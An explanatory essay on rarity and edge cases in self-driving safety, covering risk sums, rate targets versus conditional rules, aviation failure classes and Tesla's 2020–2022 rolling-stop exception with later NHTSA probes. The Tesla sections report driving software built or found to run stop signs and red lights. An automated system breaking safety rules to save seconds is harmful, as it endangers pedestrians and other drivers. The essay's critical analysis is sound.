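# Rare Situations and Edge Cases in Self-Driving Safety: How Frequency and Severity Bear on Correct Behaviour

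## Three quantities that the word "rare" confuses

Self-driving cars use cameras, other sensors and software to do some or all of a driver's work. Several companies run them on public roads, some with paying passengers and nobody at the wheel. When one of these cars does something wrong, its maker or its defenders often reply that the situation was rare, or that it was an "edge case", a phrase with more than one meaning in the field. Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of such cars for about 30 years, objects in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that companies too often use the phrase as "a deflection excuse for an embarrassing news story". But rarity can be a good reason to ask less of a machine, since nobody can design a car for every conceivable event. It is hard to tell when rarity is a good reason and when it is an excuse, and it helps to start by asking what exactly the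 speaker is calling rare.

### The basic terms

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a car without a human driver's continuous attention. In the engineering society SAE International's standard vocabulary, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), these are the systems at Levels 3 to 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. Driver assistance also steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it and stays responsible. Under SAE's chart of the levels, a person using driver assistance is still driving, even with both feet off the pedals. Tesla's consumer "Full Self-Driving" is driver assistance, despite its name.

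The operational design domain (ODD) covers the roads, weather, times and other conditions in which the system may drive. It can be narrow. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system. Their running example is a car that drives itself only in traffic jams on German motorways, at up to 60 km/h. It works by day, by night and in tunnels, but hands control back to the driver in rain or before a construction site.

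A specification defines what a system must do. Engineers use it to judge whether the system's behaviour is correct, so they can miss a danger that it doesn't cover. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes. If the specification has no requirement about bad road surfaces, an engineer who follows ISO 26262, an international standard on faults in road vehicles, will find no malfunction in a car that hits a pothole at speed, and will build nothing to prevent it.

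In the United States, a recall is a formal notice in which a manufacturer reports a safety defect and its remedy to the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The remedy can be a software update, so recalled cars don't always have to go to a garage.

### Exposure, failure probability, severity

When a company says that its car went wrong in a rare case, it may mean that the situation seldom arises, that the car nearly always handles it correctly, or that this sort of mistake seldom does much damage. People often confuse these claims, which concern different quantities. Exposure is how often, or for how much of the driving time, the system is in the situation. Failure probability is the chance that the system behaves wrongly when it is in that situation. Severity is how bad the harm would be if the wrong behaviour led to a crash.

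Multiplying the three gives the harm to expect from one situation, and adding up all situations gives the harm to expect from the car:

expected harm per mile = sum over all situations i of (exposure_i × failure probability_i × severity_i)

A rare situation can contribute more harm per mile than a common one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a common situation arises once in 10 miles, the car gets it wrong one time in a million, and each error causes 1 unit of harm. That situation contributes 0.1 × 0.000001 × 1 = 0.0000001 units per mile. Now suppose a rare situation arises once in a million miles, the car gets it wrong half the time, and each error causes 100 units of harm. That situation contributes 0.000001 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.00005 units per mile, which is 500 times as much, although it arises 100,000 times less often.

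Much of the difference comes from the severity of 100, but not all of it. With equal severities, the rare situation would still contribute five times as much as the common one because the car handles it so badly. Rarity also affects the result. At the original severity, if the rare situation arose once in a billion miles instead of once in a million, it would contribute half as much as the common one.

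Intuitions about "one in a million miles" also come from the wrong scale. Somebody who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet such a situation about once a century. A fleet is another matter. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring these cars, draws on the mileage that the robotaxi company Waymo publishes: 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025, and 200 million by February 2026. Over the longer distance a one-in-a-million-miles situation would arise about 200 times, and a car that fails half the time would get it wrong about 100 times. (The failure probability is invented; the mileage is not.)

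Engineers use versions of this sum. Werling and colleagues define risk as "expected harm", and for a short-lived hazard, such as a slower vehicle that cuts in, they multiply four factors: the rate of the scenario, the probability of the wrong behaviour, the probability of a collision and the probability of an injury. The probability of a collision reflects controllability, which is how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm once the system has behaved wrongly. The sum above leaves this factor out by treating every mistake as a crash. For a situation that lasts, such as following a truck, Werling and colleagues use the share of driving time spent in it and the rate at which the car errs during that time.

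A car's exposure to a situation depends partly on how the car drives. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) makes this objection to an earlier study that estimated exposure by observing experienced human drivers on a set route. A car that follows too closely will meet more emergencies than those drivers did. Exposure measured on human drivers may therefore be wrong for an automated car, and a situation that a developer calls rare may be rare only for human drivers.

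### Rate targets and conditional rules

A safety requirement can be written as either a rate target, which limits harm over distance or time ("no more than so much harm per mile"), or a conditional rule, which fixes what to do in a situation ("whenever X, do Y"). Exposure matters only for rate targets.

A car can meet a rate target even if it always does the wrong thing in some very rare situation, as the BMW framework shows. Werling and colleagues require the system to cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do, by some safety factor greater than 1. For illustration, they assume 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours of manual driving. When they assess a short-lived hazard, they first assume that the car gets it wrong every time. If the resulting injuries would make up only a small fraction of the acceptable risk, the developer may accept the hazard without addressing it.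 On their numbers, a situation that arises once in a billion hours could end in a severe injury every time and would still cause only one injury in that period, compared with 150 in manual driving.

This can be defensible, because the effort saved can go to hazards that hurt more people. The UN and EU regulations also leave room for this reasoning. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025), both treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline, and the EU text gives net accident statistics as an example criterion.

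Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, use both kinds of requirement side by side. They have "prescriptive" rules, which the car must always follow, and "risk-based" ones, which limit how often a bad outcome may occur. For the risk-based kind they work out the acceptable share of bad outcomes in a situation as

acceptable share = tolerable rate ÷ exposure

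If the tolerable rate is one severe outcome in 10 million hours, the car may produce a severe outcome once in 10 million encounters with a situation that arises every hour, and once in 10,000 encounters with one that arises every thousand hours. In a situation that arises only once in 10 million hours, it may do so every time. Rarer situations get more tolerance because the tolerable rate is divided by how often the situation arises. A prescriptive rule involves no such division. The car must follow the rule "Whenever the barrier at a level crossing is down, stay behind it" just as strictly on a line with one train a week as on a line with one every five minutes.

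A system can meet either kind of requirement while failing the other. If the illustrative car's target is at most 0.0001 units of harm per mile, it passes, because its two situations together produce 0.0000501, even though it does the wrong thing in half of its encounters with the rare situation. If retraining made it handle the rare situation perfectly but raised its error rate in the common one to one in 500, it would meet the conditional rule for the rare situation but produce 0.0002 units of harm per mile, twice the target.

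Testers have begun to score behavioural competence and crash rate separately. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. They credited it with 6 of 14 behavioural competencies and measured about 3 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The system did badly on both measures, so the test does not show that a system can do well on one and badly on the other, but nobody could have worked out either result from the other.

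The two kinds of requirement also differ in what it takes to show that a car has met them. Myers and Saigol consider a severe outcome that may occur once in 10 million tests. If a developer runs 10 million simulated tests and sees none, that still does not prove the car good enough, since a car exactly at the limit would get through clean 37% of the time. Two severe outcomes would not prove it too dangerous either. With a prescriptive rule, one breach settles the matter, and Myers and Saigol treat it as a sign of a design flaw. (They leave open whether a regulator should approve a car with a known flaw.)

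Both standards have drawbacks when used alone, according to an essay from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. Requiring cars only to drive better than humans on average accepts some deaths that a human would have avoided, while requiring them to match a perfect human in every manoeuvre keeps cars off the road that would have reduced deaths overall.

A more technical worry about conditional rules is that no machine can follow them without fail. Werling and colleagues write that no current perception system detects every pedestrian within 50 metres "with probability 1", and that more testing will always turn up a miss. Mobileye, a company that sells driving systems, responds by assessing perception and driving decisions separately. It judges perception by its error rate, because whether a car was in front is a matter of fact. For decisions based on that perception, it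 aims for zero crashes caused by its own car. Its leaders, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), also say in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* that a failure rate at least as good as the human one is necessary but not sufficient, and they add a duty to eliminate unreasonable risk.

The split seems right but incomplete. Software can follow the rule "whenever you detect a pedestrian in your path, brake" even if the detector sometimes misses. But some of the difficulty shifts to defining the situation and the response, which someone must do before the rule can be strict about them. Mobileye's promise holds only under formal assumptions about how other road users behave, and the company admits that driving decisions have no clear definition of "error". For example, a car that crawls past every row of parked cars in case a child runs out is as safe as possible, but it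 blocks the street.

A conditional rule can also allow for error without depending on exposure. A developer can require the car to do Y in at least 999,999 of every million encounters with X. The rule is still conditional, provided that nobody lowers that number because X is rare.

### A rare situation and a rare failure

Aviation engineers have worked with these distinctions for decades. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator advises makers of large airplanes on how to show that their systems are safe. The principle is that the worse the outcome, the rarer the failure must be:

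| Class of failure | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort, slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | 1 in a billion |

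These targets require the failure to be rare, and the FAA does not usually let a maker meet them by pointing out that the situation is rare. For a condition the airplane is designed to handle, such as landing in very poor visibility, the maker should usually assume a probability of 1, as if it occurred on every flight. Suppose, for illustration, that fog covers one landing in a hundred, and that an automatic landing system fails catastrophically in one foggy landing in 10 million. Multiplying the two gives one in a billion, which would look good enough. With the probability of fog set to 1, the rate is one in 10 million, which is a hundred times too high. Similarly, the FAA says that failures that matter only in certain phases of flight should meet the criterion in those phases, and the maker may not average the risk over the whole flight.

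The principle has exceptions. An appendix lists conditions to which a maker may assign a lower probability, and a maker can propose others if it has statistically valid data. Makers also don't have to assume that a single part fails at the same time as an extremely remote environmental condition. So extreme rarity counts in aviation, but the maker has to establish it beforehand. Even then, a calculation that puts a catastrophic failure below one in a billion does not satisfy the FAA if experience shows that the failure can occur.

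That figure might not carry over to roads because of how it was derived. In the 1960s, when the British aviation authority was certifying Concorde, it put severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to the airplane's systems. That left one in 10 million for all systems together. It then assumed that the systems could fail catastrophically in no more than a hundred ways, and gave each an equal share of one in a billion. This calculation only works if someone can count the ways to fail. Werling and colleagues concede that no method they know of can be said to find every hazard, even for a car that drives itself only in traffic jams. If the number of rare situations is unknown, a developer who accepts each one as a small fraction of the total risk cannot determine their combined risk.

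An automated driving system's operational design domain is probably the closest match to the conditions an airplane's designers meant it to handle. A company that takes its cars off the road in heavy rain reduces their exposure to it, and Werling and colleagues say that reducing exposure usually does the most to lower risk. If the company lets the cars drive in heavy rain, calling a flooded street rare doesn't reduce their exposure to one. Koopman adds that an event that could have been severe is a safety issue even when nobody gets hurt, because "getting lucky doesn't scale".

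An operator who calls an incident rare may therefore be claiming low exposure, a low failure probability or low severity, and the public record often contains evidence on only one. Which of the three, if any, can excuse wrong behaviour?

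## Tesla's rolling stop: a programmed exception to the stop-sign rule, 2020 to 2022

In October 2020 Tesla sent new software to a small group of customers who were testing its driver-assistance system, then called Full Self-Driving Beta (FSD Beta). The update let a car roll slowly through an all-way stop, an intersection where every approach has a stop sign, if the software detected nobody else nearby. Tesla deliberately programmed this exception and kept it for 15 months. The case tests whether low exposure to a danger can excuse a common behaviour, since the cars routinely came to empty intersections but very seldom to one where somebody was crossing undetected.

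### How the exception worked

Tesla described the function in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the form it filed for the recall. A car went through without a complete stop only if seven conditions held:

1. The driver had switched the function on in the FSD Beta profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
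5. The software detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection.
6. The car had sufficient visibility as it approached.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If all seven held, the car passed at somewhere between 0.1 and 5.6 mph. Otherwise it stopped.

Fred Lambert wrote in *Tesla is hit by ‘safety recall’ of all Full Self-Driving Beta cars* that the function went mostly unnoticed at first. Few cars had it then; Tom Krisher of the Associated Press put the test group at about 2,000 cars in the third quarter of 2021 and nearly 60,000 by late January 2022. Tesla introduced driving profiles in October 2021, according to Cristovao's *Tesla FSD Beta*, and drivers who chose the "Assertive" profile got the rolling stop. So the condition about profile settings can't have applied in that form during the first year.

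Tesla met NHTSA on January 10 and 19, 2022, to discuss the function, and decided on January 20 to recall 53,822 cars. Tesla told owners in its notice, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, that it took this step "proactively". Krisher writes that Tesla agreed to the recall after the two meetings. The company knew of no crash, injury or warranty claim connected with the function. The remedy was another software update, and Teslarati published the release notes, which listed the rolling stop as disabled in all profiles.

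Tesla estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect, which was part of their design rather than a malfunction. As the cause, the company wrote that the function "is designed to allow" a car through without a complete stop. Nobody disputed that the cars behaved as specified at stop signs, but NHTSA objected to the specification. The agency said, as reported by Claims Journal, that federal law bars the sale of vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable risk, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe".

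### The person the software has missed

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on Twitter that "there were no safety issues". According to Claims Journal, he wrote that the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued "if clear view with no cars or pedestrians". Tesla's recall form to NHTSA differs on both points. The top speed on the form is 5.6 mph, and the condition is that the software has *detected* no relevant cars or pedestrians, which can be true while a pedestrian is standing at the kerb.

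Suppose a Tesla is rolling through an all-way stop while somebody is crossing. The software must have initially missed this person or classed them as irrelevant, or the car would have stopped. The same is true of anyone who meets a car rolling through, although the software may still detect them a moment later and brake. An exception for empty intersections therefore removes the stop for the people who most need it, because the rest of the software isn't protecting them either.

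Koopman, the safety researcher, made this objection to Krisher at the time. He said towns often put up four-way stop signs to protect children where there is no crossing guard, and asked what happens when the software "decides a child crossing the street is not 'relevant'".

Tesla's visibility condition partly addresses the problem because it should rule out rolling stops at corners where a hedge or a parked van hides the roadside. But the software also has to judge the visibility, and it can fail to detect somebody in plain view.

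A full stop gives the cameras another second or two to pick up a pedestrian the software has missed, and the pedestrian may walk out from behind a post in that time. It also gives the human driver time to look, and the pedestrian time to see that the car has stopped and get out of the way. If the software still detects nobody and the driver isn't looking, the car will pull out anyway and hit a pedestrian who is still in its path.

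Other people also rely on the stop. A pedestrian who sees a stop sign facing the Tesla may step out because of it, and a driver who reached the intersection first will expect to go first. Neither can see which profile the Tesla's owner has chosen. Tesla's exception applied only at all-way stops, where crossing traffic must also stop, so it was safest when other drivers obeyed the rule that the Tesla was breaking.

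### What happens at stop signs

In *Analysis of motor-vehicle crashes at stop signs in four U.S. cities*, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Retting, Weinstein and Solomon (2004) put the number of police-reported crashes at American stop signs at nearly 700,000 a year, about a third of them with injuries. They reviewed police reports from 1996 to 2000 and attributed about 70% of the crashes to stop-sign violations.

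In about two-thirds of the crashes that make up the 70%, the driver claimed to have stopped first. Some may have lied to the police, but if most told the truth, the more common failure is to stop, look, and then pull out in front of someone. Drivers who didn't stop at all were a fairly small share, although their crashes caused more serious injuries.

The fatal crashes look similar. NHTSA analysed 13,627 vehicles in fatal crashes at stop signs in 1999 and 2000 and found that 21% had failed to obey the sign and 23% had failed to yield.

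Defenders of the rolling stop can use these numbers to argue that looking matters more than halting, since so many drivers stopped and still crashed. Critics can answer that failing to notice another road user is a common cause of crashes at stop signs, and that Tesla's exception relied on the car detecting all of them. The critics' argument seems stronger, but the evidence is indirect. Retting and colleagues excluded intersections with four-way stop signs, whereas Tesla's cars rolled only at all-way stops. They also studied human drivers, who may overlook different things from a camera system.

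### Thirty-nine million passes

The figures for the harm sum are illustrative here, apart from the number of cars. If each of the 53,822 cars rolled through two qualifying intersections a day, the fleet would make about 39 million passes a year:

53,822 × 2 × 365 ≈ 39 million

Suppose somebody is in or near the intersection on one approach in a thousand, and the software misses one such person in a thousand. That gives one missed person per million passes, or about 39 a year. The true number of passes was probably lower, because not every owner chose the Assertive profile.

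If there were a tenth as many people at these intersections, the fleet would miss about four a year instead of 39, but the software would be just as likely to miss each person there.

A full stop wouldn't prevent all 39 encounters, so not all of them count against the rolling stop. If the extra second or two let the software or the driver notice half of the missed people, that would be about 20 people a year. Many of them would have been unharmed anyway, because a person can be near an intersection without being in the car's path.

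The absence of known crashes before the recall is good evidence against a rate of hundreds of crashes a year, but not against a rate of a dozen. Suppose that 2,000 cars had the function until the end of September 2021, and that the number then rose steadily to 53,822 by late January. At two passes a day per car, they would have made about 8 million passes before the recall. If the real rate were one crash in 2.7 million passes, there would still be about a 5% chance of no crashes in that period, and the full fleet would have about 15 crashes a year. This reasoning also assumes that Tesla would have heard of every minor collision.

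Such a crash would usually not be very severe if the Tesla's own speed did the damage. A moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 5.6 mph it has about a twentieth of the energy it has at 25 mph. An adult might walk away from the impact, but a small child or a frail person might not. If the software hasn't detected the person, it may also keep driving after knocking them down.

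The Tesla's speed also doesn't limit anyone else's. A crossing car may run its own stop sign at 30 mph, with nearly 30 times the kinetic energy it would have at 5.6 mph, and hit the Tesla in the side. Since the software rolls only when it has detected no relevant moving car, a car it has missed could be going at any speed. Stopping at the line may prevent this crash, or it may just mean the Tesla enters the intersection two seconds later, when the other car has gone by or a different one is coming.

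The benefit to weigh against these risks is the time saved. If each roll saves two seconds, an owner whose car makes two a day saves about 24 minutes a year.

### The case for letting the car roll

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, called the recall "probably a terrible idea" in a post on his blog, 4brad's *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* (2022), and argued the point with readers in the comments. He sees safety as keeping the probability of harm over a large amount of driving below some level, which most people set by comparison with human drivers. This is a rate target, whereas Koopman treats the stop as a conditional rule, so the two would probably still disagree even if they had all the data.

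Templeton mainly argues that rolling through a deserted intersection is safe. He says a car at the function's top speed can stop in 1.1 feet, so it won't hit anybody unless its perception fails totally, which would be dangerous anywhere.

The figure of 1.1 feet is about right for the brakes alone on a dry road. But a car at 5.6 mph covers 8.2 feet every second, so it travels another 4 feet if the software takes half a second to react, or about 12 if a human driver takes a second and a half. Templeton's second point is harder to answer. A car that can't detect pedestrians will hit them on ordinary streets at 30 mph, and stopping at stop signs won't prevent that. But a detector might miss only one person in a thousand at first, and a full stop gives it time to check again, when it may find most of those it missed.

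Human behaviour also supports his case, since most drivers don't stop completely when the road is empty. McKelvie and Schamer (1988), one of the older studies listed in azbikelaw's *Stop Sign Compliance*, found that only 15% of drivers came to a complete halt when no other vehicle was about. McKelvie had concluded two years earlier that most drivers stop if another vehicle is near and merely slow down if the way seems clear. This is more or less what Tesla programmed, and it is fair to ask why a machine should obey a rule that most drivers break. Tesla owners still ask this. In August 2026 they shared a video of a police officer rolling through a stop sign, and Basenor's *FSD vs. Rolling Stops* (2026) repeated their complaint that the software has to meet a standard that the police themselves ignore.

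At its limit, Tesla's exception allowed a faster roll than the human habit does. *Strategy and safety at stop intersections in older adults* counted a pass as a rolling stop if the driver braked to under 5 mph, and as no stop at all above that. By this measure, a Tesla at Musk's 2 mph made a rolling stop, but one at 5.6 mph did not stop at all. Software errors also differ from human ones in scale. A driver who glances the wrong way makes that mistake alone, but if the software has trouble recognising, say, a child behind a stroller, every car that runs it has the same trouble at every intersection.

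The evidence from abroad is probably the strongest part of the objection. Templeton points out that many countries hardly use stop signs. They use yield signs, which let drivers roll through unless someone else has right of way, or roundabouts, which drivers can enter at nearly full speed if they are clear. He adds that these countries have better safety records than the United States, though they differ from it in many other ways, so the signs may explain little of the difference. Roundabouts do reduce collisions, by about 40% according to one American estimate. Idaho has also let cyclists roll through stop signs as if they were yield signs since 1982, and several other states have followed.

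Stopping also carries a risk, because a driver behind who expects the car to roll through may hit it. Rear-end collisions made up about 12% of the crashes that Retting and colleagues studied, but it's unclear from that figure how many happened for this reason.

### A better rule or a private exception

Koopman told Krisher that the function treated stop signs as yield signs. If Templeton is right that the United States has far too many stop signs, towns should replace many of them with yield signs, but it doesn't follow that a car may treat them as yield signs while they are still up.

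When a town changes the sign, everyone who uses the intersection can see the change, and pedestrians learn that cars may not stop. Engineers can keep the stop sign at the corner by the school, remove the one on the empty industrial road, and count crashes before and after. A roundabout's shape also slows drivers down, whatever they decide about the rule. Tesla's exception had none of these safeguards. It applied at any all-way stop on roads of 30 mph or less, including school corners, and the people crossing there could not know about it. The cyclist laws are also public, and cyclists who misjudge a gap mostly endanger themselves.

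In a remark that a reader quoted under 4brad's post, Koopman complained that owners learned how the function really behaved only from the recall, yet would have been liable if the car had hit a child. Templeton conceded that many testers didn't know the car could roll through stop signs, but said they had accepted a prototype that did thousands of illegal and dangerous things, many of them far worse, and that the rolling stop was the only deliberate one.

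That last remark can also be used against Templeton's argument. People usually forgive a rare failure because preventing it is hard, or because the effort would do more good elsewhere, as in the BMW framework's reasoning about negligible hazards. Neither reason applies to the rolling stop. The cars already halted at stop signs whenever a condition for rolling through wasn't met, so Tesla only had to switch the feature off to comply. The worse faults Templeton had in mind needed engineering work that nobody yet knew how to finish.

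Sometimes a car should break a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to avoid a person, and a ranking of rules can allow this. The rolling stop, by contrast, let the car break a safety rule to save a couple of seconds. It would be easier to defend if it had depended on facts that someone outside Tesla could check in advance, such as a list of intersections that a road authority had approved for rolling, because it would then have been close to a change in the rule.

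Templeton also questioned NHTSA's authority. He argued that the agency has traditionally judged whether a car is safe to sell, and has never banned one for being able to do 100 mph. Every other car, he said, will drive straight through a stop sign if the driver doesn't brake, yet NHTSA was faulting Tesla's for not braking all the way. His comparison overlooks that the driver of an ordinary car chooses to run the sign, whereas Tesla's software rolled the car through it and the driver had to notice in time to intervene. As Templeton says, it is unsettled whether the law gives NHTSA authority over how a car's software drives, and no court had to decide because Tesla agreed to the recall.

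### Tesla and traffic rules since the recall

Tesla's cars kept breaking traffic rules after the company removed the rolling stop, though this time no one had programmed them to. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta. *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (Krisher, 2023) reports that the cars could drive straight on from a turn-only lane, enter an intersection on a yellow light without proper caution, fail to adjust enough when the speed limit changed, or fail to stop completely at stop signs.

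NHTSA had found these problems in its own tests and asked for the recall in January. Tesla knew of 18 warranty claims that might be related, and of no injuries or deaths. Tesla carried out the recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". According to the recall documents, the faults occur in "certain rare circumstances", but NHTSA still considered the risk unreasonable because the system did not follow traffic law closely enough.

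NHTSA opened a wider investigation on October 7, 2025. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. In most of the reports, the car drove through a red light or moved into a lane of oncoming traffic. In six of the red-light cases, the car collided with other vehicles in the intersection.

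Some of the cars in the red-light cases appear to have stopped completely and then driven through the light while it was still red. So a car can stop as required and still break the rest of the rule, as the human drivers did who stopped at a stop sign and then pulled out.

Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection, in Joppa, Maryland. A failure there would look extremely rare when averaged over nearly 3 million cars, but it was a recurring hazard for people who drive through Joppa. This recurrence is why NHTSA thought the problem might be repeatable. NHTSA says Tesla has since taken action at that intersection.

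Because Full Self-Driving is driver assistance, Tesla can reply that the driver should have intervened. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter dated December 3, asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have prevented it. It also asked how many miles cars had driven with the system engaged, which is needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate. By then the agency had 62 complaints and had named violations at railroad crossings as part of the alleged defect. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, later reported one driver's claim that version 14.3.7 of the software had failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly driven into a train.

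On July 6, 2025, in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left, killing the Civic's 82-year-old driver. Local reports did not mention any driver assistance, but Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, found that Tesla had marked its driver assistance system as "Verified Engaged" in its crash report to NHTSA, meaning the system was active within 30 seconds of the impact. That entry doesn't establish whether the system was Full Self-Driving or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, or why the car didn't stop, and the police were still investigating in September 2026. The crash has no direct bearing on the rolling stop of 2020 to 2022, but it shows how severe the harm can be when a car enters an intersection at speed while another is crossing.

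Electrek reported in March 2026 that the 2025 investigation was still running. It was separate from a probe into how the system performs in poor visibility, which NHTSA had just upgraded. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* referred to the 2025 investigation in October 2026 but mentioned no recall or closure.

The petition in that article concerns Tesla's robotaxis, which run on an automated driving system rather than driver assistance. On October 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a review, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), to decide whether the complaint merits an investigation. The review covers about 1,000 vehicles and four reported incidents, none of which was a crash. UA.News reports that NHTSA has until about January 21, 2027, to decide.

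## How developers and researchers define an edge case

People usually use the phrase "edge case" when a car has done something nobody intended, whereas Tesla intended its cars to roll through empty intersections. Outside this field, as Koopman notes, the phrase can mean a value at its extreme, or one on the boundary between two behaviours. People who work on self-driving cars use it more broadly. They may mean that a situation is rare, that it combines ordinary things in an unusual way, that the training data lacked it, or that it is dangerous. Which failures can be excused by calling a situation an edge case depends on the meaning, and under some meanings none can.

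### Rare, extreme, combined or dangerous

In *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) surveyed methods for detecting edge cases and reported that a unified definition is hard to find. They also argued that no single number can mark the limit of "rare", because the limit depends on what the system can do, where it drives, what regulators require and what safety goals its maker sets.

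Under a definition adopted from earlier work by Vater and colleagues, an edge case is a novel or rare situation that needs specific design attention before a car can handle it reasonably and safely. Novel situations include e-scooters, which were an edge case when they first appeared, even if they soon became common. A rare situation is one that happens often enough in a full-scale fleet to be a problem. This sets a lower limit on frequency but no stated upper one. Because the limit applies to the whole fleet, a company that points out how seldom one driver would meet the situation has misunderstood the definition.

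In this scheme, an edge case has one extreme condition, such as exceptionally low visibility. A corner case combines conditions that are each normal, such as when somebody brakes suddenly in dense traffic on a curved road in moderate rain. Rahmani and colleagues review both together because other researchers use the words interchangeably. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) noticed the same habit when they reviewed 86 papers for *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, but they see probability as the main difference between the two terms, rather than the number of conditions.

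A car can also reach the limit of what is safe while every measurement looks ordinary. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another. Most combinations of gap and speed are safe, but if the follower is already close to the limit, it will hit the leader when the leader brakes hard. Random tests mostly sample the safe combinations, so they produce too few collisions to estimate how likely a collision is.

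Zhang and colleagues mainly use the term "critical scenario", by which they mean any scenario that may lead to harm, however often it arises. Such a scenario can combine a trigger, such as glare that makes the camera miss the car in front, with a situation in which the mistake matters, such as driving close behind that car on a highway. Glare alone may do no damage, because the software that tracks objects over time can fill in a missing frame. Very unusual situations can also be harmless. Rahmani and colleagues mention a strange object far from the road, which is an anomaly in the data but no challenge for the car.

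*Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives a stricter definition. Its example is an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. This is a corner case because a designer should expect each condition separately. It is also an edge case only if the combination is infrequent and affects the system in a new way that requires special engineering work. A situation stops being an edge case once engineers have identified and handled it, so a company that has declared a problem fixed can't call it an edge case if it comes back.

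### What the training data lacks

In his more recent essay, Koopman defines edge cases as things that the training data under-represents or leaves out, however common they are on the road. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Such clothing isn't rare, but the training data apparently included little of it because the developers had not trained the system in rain or near construction sites.

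A gap in the data can also lie between two conditions that the data covers well. If the data covers dry roads and wet roads, a frozen road falls far outside it. A damp road without puddles falls in between, and the system may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. Other gaps come from sampling. Koopman points out that someone who studies a million lottery tickets will probably see no million-dollar prize, although such prizes exist and matter more than the small ones. Severe crashes are likewise so rare per mile that the data may contain none.

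Koopman also says that a car that makes a mistake without an equipment defect has by definition met an edge case. This seems too broad. Tesla's cars rolled through stop signs because the company had programmed them to, and no amount of data would have changed that. A network that learns by imitating people may do the same even after seeing thousands of stop signs, because it also sees drivers roll past them. More data of the same kind would teach it the same habit.

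Still, the definition is useful in a public argument. If "edge case" means a situation the developer has not trained the car on enough, a company that uses the phrase admits a shortcoming.

### Three stop signs

Three kinds of stop sign in Koopman's essay show how far the definitions diverge. At a sign on a fixed post, a car should stop, let people cross and then go, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the post. If a road worker is holding the sign on a pole, the car must stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A stop sign on a student's T-shirt doesn't require a stop, but the car must still recognise the student as a pedestrian.

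| An edge case is... | Sign on a fixed post | Paddle held by a road worker | Sign on a T-shirt | Does severity count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| statistically rare | No | Depends on the cut-off | Yes | No |
| one condition at an extreme | No | No | No | No |
| an unusual combination | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| thin in the training data | Hardly ever | Yes, if the developer avoided construction sites | Very probably | No |
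| potentially harmful | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the car brakes in traffic or overlooks the wearer | Only whether harm is possible |

The fixed sign is an edge case only in the last row, yet a car that runs one at speed can kill somebody. The paddle may be the most dangerous of the three, because a car that mistakes it for a fixed sign will stop, wait for a gap and drive off, perhaps into the only open lane while oncoming traffic is using it. Whether paddles are rare depends on whose driving one counts. Encounters with them make up very little of all driving, but a person who lives beside a long construction project may pass one twice a day.

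### How developers use the terms

In *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Waymo released 4,021 short clips of real driving on which researchers can train and test their systems. Waymo describes the clips as long-tail situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. To arrive at that figure, it ran its selection process on 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. Automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or one mile in 3,100.

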